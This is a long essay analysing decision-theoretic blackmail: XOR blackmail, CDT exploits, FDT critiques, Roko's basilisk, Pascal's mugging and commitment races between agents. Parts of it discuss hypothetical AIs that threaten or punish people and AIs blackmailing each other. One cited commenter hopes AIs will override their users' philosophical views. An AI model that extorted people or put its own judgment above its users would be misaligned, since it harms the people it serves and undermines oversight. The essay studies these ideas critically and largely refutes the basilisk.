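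The predictor can be far from perfect. Suppose it always knows whether the house has termites but is right only 60% of the time about whether the owner will pay. Given the letter, the chance of termites is then about 0.67% if the owner pays and 1.49% if she refuses. Paying costs about $7,700 in expectation, including the $1,000, and refusing costs about $14,900. An EDT agent with no other information about its own choice would pay, as it would at any accuracy above about 51.3%.

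Defenders of EDT have two standard replies to cases like this, both developed for the smoking lesion. The first is Ellery Eells's tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, an agent that notices the urge can infer how likely it is to have the lesion. Smoking would then give it no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke. The second is Richard Jeffrey's ratification, which requires an agent to choose an act that it would still prefer once it knew its decision. An agent that knew it had decided not to smoke would conclude that it probably didn't have the lesion, and would then prefer to smoke.

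Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence handles the smoking lesion, and recommend that philosophers abandon that example. But they say that neither reply works against XOR blackmail. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, agrees, because the correlation is perfect. Once the letter has arrived, an owner who refuses is certain to have termites. Self-knowledge cannot weaken this link, and an owner who already expects to pay still sees refusing as terrible news.

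This argument is convincing for a perfect predictor but not for every fallible one. Suppose the predictor can read only the owner's intentions, and the owner can still change her mind unpredictably. An owner who noticed that she intended to pay could infer that the predictor had probably expected this, and so that the house was probably sound. Refusing would then give her no new evidence about termites, and she could keep her $1,000. The defences therefore work to the extent that the agent knows what the predictor based the prediction on. They fail against a predictor who foresees the final act, including any last-minute change of mind.

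### Selling boxes to CDT agents

CDT agents are safe from XOR blackmail, but a predictor can take money from them by selling them boxes. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

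Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses $0.25 on average. A CDT agent still buys a box. Let p1 and p2 be the agent's probabilities that the seller predicted it would take the first or the second box, respectively, and p0 its probability that she predicted it would take neither. The first box contains money with probability p0 + p2 and the second with probability p0 + p1. These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them must be a half or more. Because the agent can't affect what is already in the boxes, it values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50. After paying, it will believe, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

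The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer then expects to make at least $0.05 but loses about $0.055 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers not to sell the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her $0.20. A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday. It views that later choice as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by turning down both offers.

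A defender of CDT might reply that the agent could toss a coin. If the seller can't predict how the coin will land, a randomly chosen box contains $3 half the time, and the buyer makes money on average. But the seller could watch for coins and empty both boxes if she saw one. Randomising would then lose money, so a CDT agent wouldn't do it. And if the agent is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, she can predict its choice.

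Ratification doesn't help much either, because whichever option the buyer knew it would choose, it would prefer another. If it knew that it would take the first box, it would prefer the second, and vice versa. If it knew that it would take neither, it would expect both to be full and want to buy one. Schwarz, responding to Oesterheld and Conitzer, suggests that a CDT agent in this position should remain undecided, in a stable state where it doesn't prefer any option to being undecided. But the agent must eventually do something, and if the seller can predict that better than chance, she can still profit.

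One version of CDT avoids the loss. The agent could consider several probability distributions at once, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If it judged each option by the distribution that makes that option look worst, it would buy neither box, but it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Choosing a policy on Monday would prevent the certain loss of $0.20, but wouldn't change what a CDT agent does when there is only a single choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the single choice a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is more damaging than Newcomb's problem because CDT agents give up money they already had, rather than merely failing to become rich.

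Casper's survey of decision-theoretic weaknesses includes a case in which CDT agents lose without facing any predictor. Suppose smoking is worth 1 unit to people without a certain lesion and −1 to people with it, and more than three quarters of smokers have the lesion. A CDT agent that thinks it probably doesn't have the lesion smokes. Having smoked is evidence that it does, so it then accepts a bet that pays 0.5 if it has the lesion and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. Its total is −0.5 either way, when it could have had 0 by not smoking and not betting.

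Casper argues that even a superintelligent system could keep weaknesses like these, because they rarely do harm outside situations designed to exploit them. The training method may also determine which weakness a system has. In most reinforcement learning, a system learns to value each act by the rewards that follow it, so it ignores any effect its policy had on how it got into the situation, as CDT and EDT agents do when they pay for mechanical blackmail. Casper expects systems that learn only from what actually happened to behave more like EDT agents, and systems that also learn from what other acts would have earned to behave more like CDT agents. These predictions are theoretical, but they fit the shift towards CDT in the experiment with copies of Kimi K2.6.

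### Who simulates whom?

These predictors get their predictions for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. Its main example shows how this can help both sides. Alice has $100,000, and a company called Bobble offers to invest it using an AI. If Bobble is honest, the investment makes $50,000, which they share equally. If not, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice can't trust Bobble, so she keeps her money in the bank.

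Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which lets Alice run a simulation for $7,000 to find out whether it will cheat her. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. On average, she is $16,250 better off than if she had walked away, and Bobble is $25,000 better off. But a second equilibrium remains, in which Alice expects Bobble to cheat and walks away without running the simulation.

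Simulation can also harm the player who uses it, as in this game. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First player: down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The second player does better by choosing left, whatever the first player does. The first player expects this and chooses down, so the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. Now suppose the first player always simulates the second and responds in the best way. If the second player chooses left, the first will choose down, and the second will get 1. If the second player chooses right, the first will choose up, and the second will get 2. The second player therefore chooses right, and the first player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Being predictable lets the second player commit to choosing right. Kovařík and colleagues also describe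 games where simulation harms both players, because they can cooperate only while the simulated player keeps something private.

They don't model blackmail, but the same reasoning extends to it. If a blackmailer always simulates her target and then does what is best for her, the target should refuse to pay, because she will foresee the refusal and leave it alone. If the target always simulates the blackmailer and then does what is best for it, she should commit to harming it unless it pays, because it will foresee this and pay. The ability to simulate can therefore create a threat that would not otherwise have worked, but here the ability is the target's.

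The first half of this argument depends on the model's assumption that a player who simulates always makes the best response to what it finds. Such a player never carries out a threat when doing so would leave it worse off. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their results and leave other kinds of simulator for future work. A blackmailer who simulated her target, found that it would refuse and threatened it anyway would fall outside the model.

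### Is it rational to refuse?

Many philosophers think FDT agents are wrong to refuse even if refusers do better on average. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone who has been indiscreet and can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a warning to others. Schwarz calls it "insane" not to pay, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

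FDT agents would refuse less often than this example suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is better only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. An FDT agent would therefore pay an ordinary, very reliable blackmailer. But if the blackmailer were reliable enough, the agent would accept ruin to save $1, and Schwarz objects to that.

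MacAskill (2019) makes a similar objection in *A critique of functional decision theory*, based on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each of its options will lead to should choose the one with the best outcome. The recipient of the letter in mechanical blackmail knows that paying will cost $1,000 and refusing will cost $1,000,000, so an FDT agent that refuses violates the principle.

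Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent that would pay the blackmailer is more likely to be blackmailed. Their FDT agent wouldn't want to switch to CDT even briefly after receiving the letter, because a procedure that made such exceptions would attract blackmail. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime should take such effects into account. But he thinks this bears on which agents to build and doesn't show that refusing is rational for someone who already faces the threat. He also admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. The engineer's lifetime comparison is the relevant one for judging which agents lose most to blackmail, because it takes into account the threats that an agent never receives.

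The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Schwarz would compare agents in the same situation, however they got there, and anyone who has already received the threat does better by paying. One reader objected in the comments on his review that a perfect predictor would never threaten a refuser, so this comparison includes an impossible case. Schwarz answered that he had in mind fallible predictors, which do sometimes threaten refusers. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but doesn't think this is the right test.

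Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose not to have children in this situation, his father probably wouldn't have had him, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place would have no children and be happy.

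The same reader replied that if every generation reasons this way, we have to ask why the first ancestor had children, and the story becomes inconsistent. That reply works only if each son's choice matches his father's perfectly, but Schwarz again had a looser connection in mind. A better reply is that the comparison leaves out the people who were never born. A family of CDT agents would have happier members but fewer of them. If never existing counts as a loss, as it does for the man in the story, it isn't clear that the FDT family does worse.

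Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem itself. They don't claim that it does best in every case, since someone could always punish agents simply for following FDT. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses and others might not. This game seems unfair even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. Schwarz suspects that any definition on which FDT always wins would have to be designed for that purpose.

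A more technical objection is that FDT requires an agent to reason from mathematical falsehoods. If the agent's procedure in fact outputs "refuse", then to evaluate paying it must suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a falsehood, including that the blackmailer sends no letter and that she sends two. Without some rule about what to hold fixed, the agent can't work out how much paying would cost. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents in a deterministic world must also imagine doing things that they can't do. Schwarz answers that a CDT agent doesn't have to imagine anything mathematically impossible, since it can imagine that it had a different procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which later presented a version of FDT in a leading philosophy journal, relies on the same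 kind of supposition as the original.

MacAskill also argues that FDT is deeply indeterminate. Its recommendations depend on whether a predictor counts as running the agent's procedure, and there may be no clear answer. A blackmailer with a perfect copy of the agent presumably counts. A blackmailer who has noticed that agents of a certain type never pay may predict the agent just as well without running anything like its procedure. If an FDT agent decides that this blackmailer's prediction doesn't depend on its procedure, it will treat the threat as settled and pay, as a CDT agent would. Distant agents are especially likely to rely on such general knowledge, so an FDT agent may not know whether FDT recommends refusing them.

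A CDT agent can also refuse blackmail. Schwarz proposes one with a vengeful streak, which would rather bring down the blackmailer than submit to her. In mechanical blackmail, it would refuse if it valued revenge at more than $999,000, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave it alone. It wouldn't need to imagine anything impossible, and evolution may have given people a similar trait. But the vengeful agent refuses whether or not refusing deters anyone. Against a blackmailer who threatens everyone, it would lose $1,000,000 every time, while an FDT agent that was sure it faced such a blackmailer would pay the $1,000.

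## Can an imagined agent extort someone who thinks about it?

The blackmailers described so far all exist, and their targets learn of them by letter. In two well-known arguments, the extorter may not exist. One is Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. The other is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises or threatens something so large that even a tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth seems to justify paying.

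### Roko's argument

A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog whose members often discussed decision theory and advanced AI. The legendary basilisk kills with a glance. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki entry on the affair, the argument got its name because merely hearing it would supposedly put people in danger. It has roughly five premises:

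1. People will one day build a superintelligent AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection, a goal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had called "coherent extrapolated volition".
2. This AI would want to have existed as early as possible, so it benefits if people in its past gave money to bring that about safely.
3. It will carry out a threat even when it is too late to influence the target, because it doesn't follow CDT.
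4. Some people alive today can predict that it will do this.
5. Those people will give more if they expect punishment for not giving.

Roko concluded that the AI might punish everyone who had known about risks to human survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing those risks. It would especially target people who had thought about the argument, since they had the best chance of predicting the punishment. He meant this as a reason never to build an AI with that goal, though many later readers took it for an appeal for donations.

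The Alignment Forum entry restates the idea with two agents. Alice lives first and knows the source code of Bob, who will exist later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she does better to leave the money. She doesn't need an unusual decision theory to conclude this, because what she does now causes what Bob does later. Bob does need one, because by the time he runs, the money is either there or not. If he were a CDT agent, he wouldn't use any resources to punish her, and Alice would see this in his code and keep her money.

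Most commenters on LessWrong rejected Roko's argument. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that the idea gave one person at an AI research institute terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky didn't want it to do the same to others. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko's version could be right, but feared that somebody might find a variant that worked, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

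The ban made the idea famous. RationalWiki, an outside website, took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the users couldn't discuss the subject on their own site to correct this. By 2014, *Slate* was calling the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Hardly anyone who repeated the claim that LessWrong's users believed the argument offered evidence beyond the ban. Gwern, a longstanding LessWrong user, reported that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously.

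### Would the AI gain anything by punishing people?

Once the AI exists, punishing people for not having helped uses resources and doesn't change the past. In a 2014 statement, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument, but admitted that it is decisive only if the AI follows CDT. An AI that chooses by policy might punish people because its policy affects what others predicted. An FDT agent refuses to pay after the blackmailer's letter has come for much the same reason.

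The question is then how much the policy affects. Let h1 be the probability that a person helps if the AI's policy is to punish those who don't, and h0 the probability that the person helps if it isn't. If help is worth b to the AI and punishing someone costs it c, the policy is worthwhile only if

(h1 − h0) × b > (1 − h1) × c

Suppose an agent gains 1,000 times as much from a person's help as it loses by punishing someone, and very few people help whether or not it has a policy of punishing those who don't. The policy is then worthwhile if it raises the probability of help by more than about 0.1 percentage points. One LessWrong reader made this point in reply to Yudkowsky's statement, asking why an AI wouldn't torture people if that even slightly increased the chance of their cooperating.

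But h1 and h0 depend on the AI's actual policy, and people's fear of punishment may be unrelated to that policy. Someone frightened into helping by a forum post will help just as much if the AI later punishes nobody. In that case h1 equals h0, and the AI would lose c by punishing and gain nothing. As Yudkowsky put it, a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe in the threat without having to carry it out. It has a reason to follow through only if people can tell a real threat from a bluff. Even then, like an ordinary blackmailer, it has no reason to follow through if they would refuse anyway.

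Another problem with Roko's version is that its AI is supposed to want what humanity wants. Torture and blackmail conflict with common human values, and Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no AI with this goal would use them. Such an AI would care about the people it hurt, so c would include their suffering and be very large. For a cruel AI, c could be smaller, but that isn't the AI in the first premise, and people have less idea what it would want from them.

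### Can a human predict it well enough?

Alice knows Bob's code exactly, but nobody has the code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. For two programs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, they need detailed knowledge of each other to verify that neither will cheat. The target of a basilisk would need the same kind of knowledge to give the extorter a reason to follow through on its threat.

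Raemon (2023), writing on behalf of LessWrong's moderators in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, makes a similar point about computing power. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. A human who vaguely imagines some future AI isn't simulating it in that much detail.

Computing power may be the wrong measure, though, because prediction doesn't always require simulation. Raemon also quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents would rely mostly on short proofs about each other because simulations take so much computing power. One anxious reader found this "a bit more scary". If a general argument is enough for prediction, people might expose themselves just by thinking about an AI's general characteristics, as this reader had.

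However, nobody has premises that could prove an AI would punish people rather than bluff. People can guess that a superintelligence would be very capable and might wish it had existed sooner, but both guesses would also be true of an AI that bluffs. For humans, this is the strongest objection to the basilisk, and it holds whatever decision theory the AI follows and however few resources it needs to punish people.

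### Do rival demands cancel out?

Someone who still believes that a future AI will punish people must decide which AI to obey. Suppose exactly one of a thousand equally likely AIs will come to exist, and each would punish anyone who hadn't given everything to its own cause. Obeying one means defying the other 999, so it removes only a thousandth of the risk.

Some possible AIs might even punish people for helping, because they could have been competing with the AI that was helped or could want to discourage people from giving in to threats. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI might cancel out the effects of anything people did in response to real blackmail, so that no blackmailer would gain from it.

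Let p₁ be the probability that an AI will punish a person for not helping, and p₂ the probability that one will punish them equally harshly for helping. If H is the harm, helping is worthwhile only if

(p₁ − p₂) × H > cost of helping

The person can be right to ignore both probabilities even if they aren't equal. If the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as giving up the money, any difference of less than 0.1 percentage points is too small to justify paying. A believer could fairly object that p₁ must be larger, because an AI has an obvious reason to want people to have built it. But the difference can't be greater than p₁, which is small if the AI gains nothing by punishing people who can't predict it.

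### The distress is real

Fear is the only harm people have reported from the basilisk. According to Raemon, LessWrong's moderators hear "once a month or so" from a new user worried about it or something similar. Other users used to explain why the newcomer needn't worry, but the newcomer would then raise a case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon's impression is that such people are caught in a loop of anxiety, which they keep going by trying to understand the subject completely.

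Raemon therefore advises them to stop trying to settle the question and turn to something else. Most of the suggestions are ordinary, such as sleep, exercise and time with friends. It may also help to ask one friend to take the problem seriously for a conversation or two, and then try to move on. Raemon recommends a therapist for people who are very distressed, and suggests that anyone with persistent, intrusive thoughts ask a psychiatrist about depression and anxiety. Raemon guesses that these conditions matter in more than 30% of cases where the worry lasts over a month. A commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade.

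Raemon also argues for leaving the subject alone, because thinking about extortion by imagined agents makes things worse if the danger is real, and worrying about it wastes time if it isn't. This omits the possibility that more thought would reveal a useful precaution, which Raemon lists elsewhere in the post, though a frightened newcomer is unlikely to find one.

Raemon admits that the evidence for the advice is thin. The moderators see only the people who write to them, and Raemon had not yet seen anybody go from very worried to not worried. But Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, don't fear extortion, and get on with their lives.

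### When AIs can predict one another

One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what will happen once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, as Alice inspects Bob's. If so, the objection that the target can't predict the extorter would no longer apply, and an AI that chose by policy could have a reason to carry out its threats.

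The same transparency would protect a target that was going to refuse, so whether the extorter or the target benefits may depend on who commits first. No one has proved whether updateless agents can be blackmailed, and the Alignment Forum entry describes defining an equilibrium without blackmail as an unsolved problem.

The commenter thought that humans probably won't solve the underlying philosophical problems soon without help from a superintelligence. The commenter therefore wanted AIs to become better at philosophy as their other abilities improve, so they can correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them.

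### A promise that outgrows any doubt

Pascal's mugging doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a vast number of people. An agent that maximises expected value should pay if

p × U > cost

where p is the probability that paying will prevent the harm and U is the value at stake. The agent may think that p is absurdly small. But the stranger chooses U, and can always choose a bigger one.

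Yudkowsky's number of victims was 3^^^^3, in a notation for repeated exponentiation. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion 3s in it. The number 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still, yet it takes only six characters to write. A common way of setting priors is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Since a short description can specify an enormous number, U can grow much faster than p shrinks.

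Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explains this with smaller numbers. Suppose the stranger claims to have power over a googol (10^100) lives. If the story behind this claim takes more than 332 bits to describe, its prior probability is below 1 in a googol, so the expected number of lives at stake is less than one. The story could well be that complicated. The stranger can then raise his claim to a googolplex (10^googol) lives. This adds only a few bits to the description, which would have to be more than a googol bits long to keep the expected number below one.

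In general, an agent is safe from such offers only if p shrinks at least as fast as U grows. Otherwise, some value of U will be large enough to justify paying, whatever the cost and however low p starts.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the best-known version as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay double its contents tomorrow, then ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal answers that this is even less likely, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

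The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal values each extra day equally, however many he already has. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would only break even, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. This offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

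Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to name a single probability for every promise before he had heard any of them. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, wrote a different continuation, in which he refuses to do this. He says that the probability of getting x days is

1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

so that his expected gain is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that his boss has a rule. For any promise of x days, 2 to the power of x other people are silently making Pascal the same promise. Pascal had thought that the chance of hearing a promise of x days was 1 in 2 to the power of x, so this exactly offsets it. Each possible promise now adds close to a millionth of a day to his expected gain, and because there are infinitely many of them, the total is infinite. It is still infinite if he thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000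 quadrillion chance that the boss is telling the truth.

Pascal could choose a function that falls even faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet, and the mugger could invent another boss.

### What each way out costs

These defences all have drawbacks, because, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any guaranteed good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory sometimes permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

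Suppose someone trades a guaranteed good for a 99% chance of something vastly better. Each further trade cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and again multiplies the prize. Each trade looks good, but after 2,300 of them the chance of getting anything is less than one in ten billion. Someone who accepts every trade, and agrees that the improvements add up, is reckless. Someone who stops at some point, however large the next prize, is timid. The only other option is to hold that each trade is an improvement but the last position is worse than the first, and anyone with such preferences can be led through a series of trades back to where they started, paying a little at every step.

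Bostrom's Pascal is reckless, so anyone who invents a large enough payoff can take his money. Yudkowsky also points out that if possible payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the sum that gives an act's expected value does not converge. The agent then can't compare even everyday options, whether or not a mugger is present.

**Bounded utility** avoids this by capping how much any outcome can be worth. If nothing can be worth more than a million happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of any outcome is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, so Pascal should keep his wallet. But a cap also makes an agent timid about risk. Suppose the cap is 100, and an agent is certain to get something worth 99.9. A gamble with a 99.8% chance of a better prize, and otherwise nothing, can't be worth more than 99.8. The agent must turn it down even if the prize is a blissful life for everyone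 who will ever live. An agent that cares about saving lives would also have to treat each additional life as worth almost nothing once enough lives were safe.

Another timid approach is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. If the threshold is 1 in 10 quadrillion, a good outcome can go from counting in full to not counting at all when its probability falls slightly. Hiller and Hasan's mugger raises the further problem that one can divide any large risk into tiny ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he will knock Pascal out, spread evenly over a quadrillion possible moments. The chance at any one moment is 1 in 100 quadrillion, which is below the threshold. If Pascal treats each of these chances as zero, he has no reason to step back.

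The **leverage penalty**, which Yudkowsky credits to Robin Hanson, makes p shrink in proportion to the number of people affected. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives the rule as roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people. The mugger then gains nothing by raising his offer. There is an independent reason for this rule. If a googolplex people depend on one person's decision, hardly any of the people who exist can be that person, so anybody who seems to be in that position is probably wrong. (In Bostrom's version only Pascal benefits, so one would have to count days instead of people. In a life of 1,000 quadrillion days, only one is the day of the deal.)

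Yudkowsky objects that an agent with this prior can never learn that it has so much influence. In his example, the stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers. The agent would need about a googol bits of evidence to believe that the stranger can save a googolplex lives, but its eyes supply only something like a million bits a second. It would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted all the data if the theory implied that humanity could one day create a googolplex people.

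The agent may still act sensibly. If the stranger tears open the sky and this makes his story a billion times as likely, the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, and the agent pays while still almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this combination odd. Even without any evidence, the penalty also lets the agent expect to save one life for five dollars, so he combined it with the usual penalty for complexity. He couldn't think of a better prior, but called the problem "wide-open".

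This penalty isn't needed for moderately large numbers. Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's figure of 1,000 quadrillion days was too small to show the difficulty, because he would happily assign a probability below 1 in 1,000 quadrillion to a random person having magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) shows that a mugger doesn't need to claim such powers. His mugger shows Pascal research indicating that Earth could stay habitable for a billion years, long enough for perhaps ten quadrillion people to live. An act with a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing extinction would then save ten lives on average. Doubting that magic exists doesn't help the agent in this case, because the evidence about the stakes is ordinary.

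### Must the possibilities balance exactly?

A more conservative reply keeps expected value and unbounded utility but holds that an opposite possibility cancels out the mugger's offer. Perhaps someone else in the alley will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Hiller and Hasan argue that this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to a remote possibility on one side of the choice, so that he overlooks equally remote ones on the other. Once Pascal notices them, he can ignore both. He still has to take small risks seriously when they aren't balanced. For instance, stepping back makes him less likely to be hit at every one of those quadrillion moments.

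Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reply in 2007 because it works only if the two sides match almost perfectly. The inequality that applied to rival AIs also applies here, but with far higher stakes. For the reply to work in Bostrom's example, the probability of a reward for paying and the probability of a reward for refusing must be within 1 in 1,000 quadrillion of each other. Since Pascal puts the first at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the second can differ from it by no more than 1%. If the reward were a googolplex days, the two probabilities would have to agree to about a googol decimal places.

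The mugger's words are also some evidence for his claim. A reader of the 2007 post argued that the stranger might just as well kill the people if he got the money. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that anyone with such powers would have little reason to ask for a wallet, so the request is no sign that the story is true. But if their point makes a reward for paying even slightly less likely than a reward for refusing, the huge stakes favour refusing, and Pascal should keep his wallet even at gunpoint.

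Hiller and Hasan's best defence is that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, and most people would probably agree. But lacking a reason to think one probability is larger doesn't give him a reason to think they are equal, and nobody has derived the exact balance from a prior that an agent could use. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) considers another modest reply, in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. An astronomical estimate may well indicate a mistake, but if there is any fixed chance that the calculation is right, the mugger can raise his offer to compensate.

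### Conduct and stakes

The two arguments fail for different reasons. Roko's argument depends on what a future agent would do and whether people can predict it. A worse punishment makes the target more afraid but doesn't help the target tell whether the threat is real, so the AI has no more reason to carry out the threat. The mugger's argument doesn't require him to have any reason to follow through. It applies even if the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in 10 quadrillion, and his victim can follow any decision theory that tells it to maximise an unbounded expected value, including CDT.

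The defences differ too. Refusing threats protects people from the basilisk by removing its incentive to threaten them, but it doesn't protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who makes him an offer instead. Bounded utility would stop the mugger, but it wouldn't protect someone who could really predict the AI, because an ordinary punishment would be enough to extort money from them.

People can also combine the arguments by saying that even a tiny chance of endless torture outweighs anything they could lose by obeying. Showing that the AI has little incentive, or that humans can't predict it, then only lowers that chance. This may be partly why explanations so rarely satisfied LessWrong's frightened newcomers. Each answer dealt with one more case, but any remaining doubt is enough for someone who puts no limit on the stakes.

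## Can learning about other agents weaken your position?

A player who simulates another can end up worse off, because the other player can exploit its predictable response. The same can happen with any way of learning about other agents, including thinking about them.

### Yielding to whoever committed first

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. One driver can win by throwing their steering wheel out of the window. The other sees that the first can no longer turn, and swerves.

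In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo extends this to any agent that chooses purely by expected consequences and ignores how the situation arose. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and usually give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them bargain, the one that binds itself first can get much more than the other. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, which creates a commitment race.

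Concern for reputation often keeps people from giving in to threats. A child who expects to meet the same bully every day has a reason to refuse to hand over his lunch money. Reputation matters less when a single encounter has very high stakes, or when nobody else will hear how it went.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose A lived a million years before B. B settles on a demand without thinking about A, while A works out what B will demand before deciding what to do. If A then gives B what it wants, B has won the race even though A acted long before B existed.

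An agent that refuses to model distant agents doesn't stop them from modelling it. Suppose a driver in a game of chicken wears a blindfold so that she can't see the other driver throw away his steering wheel, since a commitment can only influence those who know about it. The other driver can still see the blindfold, and now knows that she will act on a guess.

### A division of 100

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide. Each can commit to demanding 60 or wait to see what the other does. Each cell lists A's share, then B's.

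| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A always checks whether B has committed and then makes its best response, it accepts 40 whenever B has committed. If B knows this, it will commit, and A will get 40. If A couldn't check, B would risk a clash by committing.

Now suppose that both must choose without looking, and that A thinks B will commit with probability c. Committing is worth 60(1 − c) to A, and waiting is worth 40c + 50(1 − c), or 50 − 10c. Committing is better when c is below 20%. If each agent commits exactly 20% of the time, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Both then expect 48, and they clash 4% of the time. (There are two other equilibria, in which one agent always commits and the other always waits, but two similar agents with no contact have no obvious way to decide which of them should wait.)

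This race lowers each agent's average payoff by only 2 units, but the loss is much greater when the demands are larger. If agents can commit only to some demand D between 50 and 100, each commits with probability (D − 50)/50.

| Demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | What each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

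These figures also hold only if each agent is right about the other. If both think there is only a 10% chance that the other will commit to demanding 60, each expects 54 from committing and 49 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing. Distant agents never see the result, so they can't learn from it.

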